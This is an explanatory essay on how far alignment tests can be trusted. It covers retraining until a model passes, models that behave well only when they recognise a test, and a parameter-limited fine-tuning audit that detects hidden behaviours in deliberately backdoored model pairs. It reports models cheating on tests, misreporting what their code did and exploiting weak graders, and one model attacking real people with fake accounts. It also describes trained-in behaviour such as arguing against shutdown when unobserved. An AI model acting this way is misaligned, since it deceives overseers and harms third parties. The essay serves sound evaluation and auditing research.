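The calculation also treats each training idea as having an independent 10% chance of working. But the ideas come from one research community, which may share blind spots, and many may be small variations on one method. Alignment might also be easy enough that many ideas work, or so hard that none do.

Suppose these two possibilities are equally likely, and that 20% of ideas work in the easier world and none in the harder one. The average is still 10%. In the easier world, 18% of models are aligned and pass (0.2 × 0.9), while 8% are misaligned and pass (0.8 × 0.1). The chance that a passing model is aligned is 18 / 26, or 69%. In the harder world it is zero, but misaligned models still pass 10% of the time, so a developer who keeps retraining gets a pass there too. Overall,

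P(model kept is aligned) = 0.5 × 69% + 0.5 × 0% = 35%

If the first model passes, the chance is still 50%, because first-time passes are more common in the easier world. Every failure makes the harder world more likely, so a later pass is weaker evidence:

| First pass comes on | Chance that the model is aligned |
|---|---|
| Run 1 | 50% |
| Run 6 | 34% |
| Run 11 | 19% |

A developer should therefore report how many models failed before one passed. Setting a limit on failures in advance also helps. If the developer gives up after five failures, a model that passes has a 45% chance of being aligned, though 41% of the time no model will pass. The developer then has to be willing to give up, which is difficult after paying for five training runs.

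The usual reply is that testing helps only when some alignment ideas work and others don't, and that this is likely even if alignment is fairly easy. That seems right, and it is a good reason to run the test, but not to trust a model that passes on the tenth attempt as much as one that passes on the first.

### Measures that may belong in training

A stronger objection is that some measures of alignment are more useful in training than as tests. The odds that a model is aligned after it passes a test are the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, and training on a measure can change both. It usually makes the measure a worse test, which lowers the ratio. But if the training also makes more models aligned, the odds after a pass may still rise.

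For example, suppose training on a measure raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%, while the pass rates become 95% for aligned models and 50% for misaligned ones. The odds after a pass are

(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.95 / 0.5) = 1.27

which is a 56% chance of alignment, better than the original 50%. It also takes only about 1.5 runs to get a pass instead of 5.6. If training raised the share of aligned models only to 15%, the chance after a pass would be 25%, and the developer would have done better to keep the measure out of training.

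Timing may also matter. A model early in training may be too weak to fake good behaviour, so rewarding good behaviour then could shape its goals, and those goals might persist as it becomes more capable. Giving the same reward to a finished, highly capable model might only teach it to fake. This is a reason to use some measures early and keep others for the final test, but no one has shown which measures belong in which group.

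Developers can also use the test to judge ideas for training aligned models. If an idea reliably produces either aligned or misaligned models, testing three cheap trial models gives more evidence about it than testing one. Under the original pass rates, a good idea would pass at least two of three tests 97% of the time, and a bad one 3% of the time. An idea that passed at least two would have a 79% chance of being good. This assumes that the test's mistakes are independent from run to run, and that cheap models behave like expensive ones.

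### Models that recognise a test

The discussion so far assumes that a misaligned model passes by luck or because training taught it to. A misaligned model with evaluation awareness might also pass by behaving well whenever it recognises a test, even one it was never trained on.

Suppose half of the 900 misaligned models do this. All 450 of them pass, along with 45 of the other misaligned models and 90 aligned models. The chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 15%. Selection also raises the share of misaligned models that recognise the test, from half before testing to 91% among those that pass.

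Evidence emerged in late 2026 that leading models often recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for approved organisations.

To measure evaluation awareness, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity review each transcript from an automated audit. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

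These figures appear in the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. This is a serious gap for anyone choosing between models. If awareness changed only the wording of an answer, the test result is still useful, but if it stopped the model from doing something harmful, the result could be badly misleading. Anthropic asks its models to behave the same way whether or not they notice signs of a test, rather than to ignore those signs.

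In 96% of runs of one test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. This is higher than Anthropic's 43%, but the two figures don't conflict, because considering the possibility is much weaker than acting on it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents its results as part of a wider trend in which several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

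### How awareness distorts a comparison

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect on behaviour directly. The models worked in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, the first line of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
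|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor both with and without the line labelling the task as a test, so part of the improvement doesn't depend on the label. But the gap between the two versions was 23 points without the line and 46 points with it, so a comparison using only the labelled test would have made the improvement look twice as large. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

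The same post reports results from a benchmark for cheating that peralice helps to develop. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5, the next best model, in about 30%. Fable looked so honest that peralice at first suspected the graders had wrongly marked some of its runs as cheating, but on closer inspection Fable had misreported what its own code did. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. Peralice tentatively concludes that Fable misleads, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The threefold difference on the benchmark may mostly reflect how recognisable its traps are, so it could mislead a developer who chose between the models on that result alone.

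A model's awareness that it is being tested can also hide a difference between candidates. Suppose candidate A never takes a forbidden shortcut, while candidate B avoids shortcuts only when a task looks like a test. The two behave identically on a recognisable test and differ only after release, so neither a person looking for disagreements nor model diffing on the test answers will find any.

A useful check is to run each candidate on the same tasks with and without a notice that the tasks are a test. A large change, such as Fable 5.2's 27 points, suggests that test results may not carry over to ordinary use. But a small change is only weak evidence that they will, because the model may recognise both versions as tests.

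### Bad behaviour in a test still counts

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI, Anthropic's earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

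*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

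The investigators therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This also makes sense when choosing among candidates. A developer should discount a good result if the model may have recognised the test, but a model's belief that it was being tested is a weak reason to excuse a bad result, since it could believe the same thing in real use.

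Newer models did better in this kind of situation, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the reason. It could be better training or greater awareness of evaluations. A pass rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because more models would pass in either case.

### Telling apart models that differ only in a hidden behaviour

To test whether an audit can detect a hidden difference between two models, researchers need pairs whose differences they already know. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five such pairs from the open-weight model Qwen3-8B.

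In each pair, one model behaved badly only when told in its instructions that nobody would review its answers. The five bad behaviours were endorsing faulty reasoning, leaving out obvious risks, stopping before finishing a task, arguing against being shut down, and recommending a tempting quick fix over a better long-term option. The other model was trained on the same prompts but learned to give a good answer every time. The pairs imitate, in a simple way, what evaluation awareness could produce, since the first model's behaviour depends on whether anyone appears to be checking.

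Kane and colleagues questioned each model using ten established techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour, collecting 100 answers per technique. The bad models' answers revealed such behaviour no more often than their partners' answers did.

Their own method, limited-parameter fine-tuning, measures how easily a model learns the suspected behaviour:

1. The auditor collects a few hundred open examples of the behaviour, without the instructions that trigger it.
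2. Each candidate trains briefly on these examples, but only a small random share of its parameters, usually 3–25%, may change.
3. At regular intervals, an AI judge scores how strongly the candidate shows the behaviour on new prompts.
4. The auditor compares the scores. A candidate that picks up the behaviour unusually easily probably had it already.

A model that already has the behaviour in some situations needs only a small change to show it everywhere, while a model without it has more to learn. This difference shows only if the number of parameters that can change is limited. If too few can change, neither model learns anything, and if all of them can, both learn the behaviour.

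Some behaviours are harder to learn than others, so the method can also express the score as a fraction of what full training achieves:

recovered share = score when a fraction of the parameters can change / score when all can change

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Five bad models, each compared with its partner | Told apart in 5 of 5 pairs |
| The same five models without partners, each trained on all five behaviours in turn | Hidden behaviour identified in 4 of 5 |
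| Seven models from the AuditBench collection, each compared with the original Qwen3-14B | Told apart in 7 of 7 |

The model that failed in the second row was the one that stopped before finishing tasks. All five models, including the one that already had this behaviour, struggled to learn it from so few parameters.

AuditBench is a harder test in some ways. Other researchers made its models, gave them hidden behaviours and then trained them not to confess. Kane and colleagues also used examples related to the hidden behaviour rather than direct examples of it. For a model trained to be sceptical of certain AI laws, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and called for the rapid release of advanced models. But the seven models were not a random selection, because Kane and colleagues first filtered the collection for models that showed their behaviour clearly. They also compared against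 the original model instead of a partner with similar training, so some of the difference might come from the extra training.

The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had deliberately added. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but only on prompts that are hard to find. With 5% of the adjustable parameters free to change, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large prompt search had not found in the model.

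### What the hit rates leave open

Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of about 55%, and seven out of seven with about 65%. Kane and colleagues also say they have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm. Without both rates, a developer can't calculate how much a clean result should raise confidence in a model.

Suppose a later study found that the method flags 80% of misaligned models and 10% of aligned ones. A developer could apply it to the model that passed the original test, which has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the method didn't flag the model, the odds of alignment would become 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, or an 82% chance. This estimate assumes that the two checks don't tend to miss the same models and that the developer hasn't trained against either.

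The amount of computing required seems manageable. All the experiments took about 541 hours on a single graphics processor, mostly to build and compare many small models, though a frontier model would need far more. The auditor must be able to fine-tune the candidates, and outsiders rarely have the access this method requires. The audit also shows that a behaviour is present but not what triggers it, so someone still has to work out how much harm it could do in use.

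Most of the human judgement goes into deciding which behaviours to test for. Each set of examples tests for one behaviour, and Kane and colleagues tried only a few. An auditor could check two candidates for flattery, laziness and resistance to shutdown, find no difference, and release the one that deletes backups when nobody is watching.
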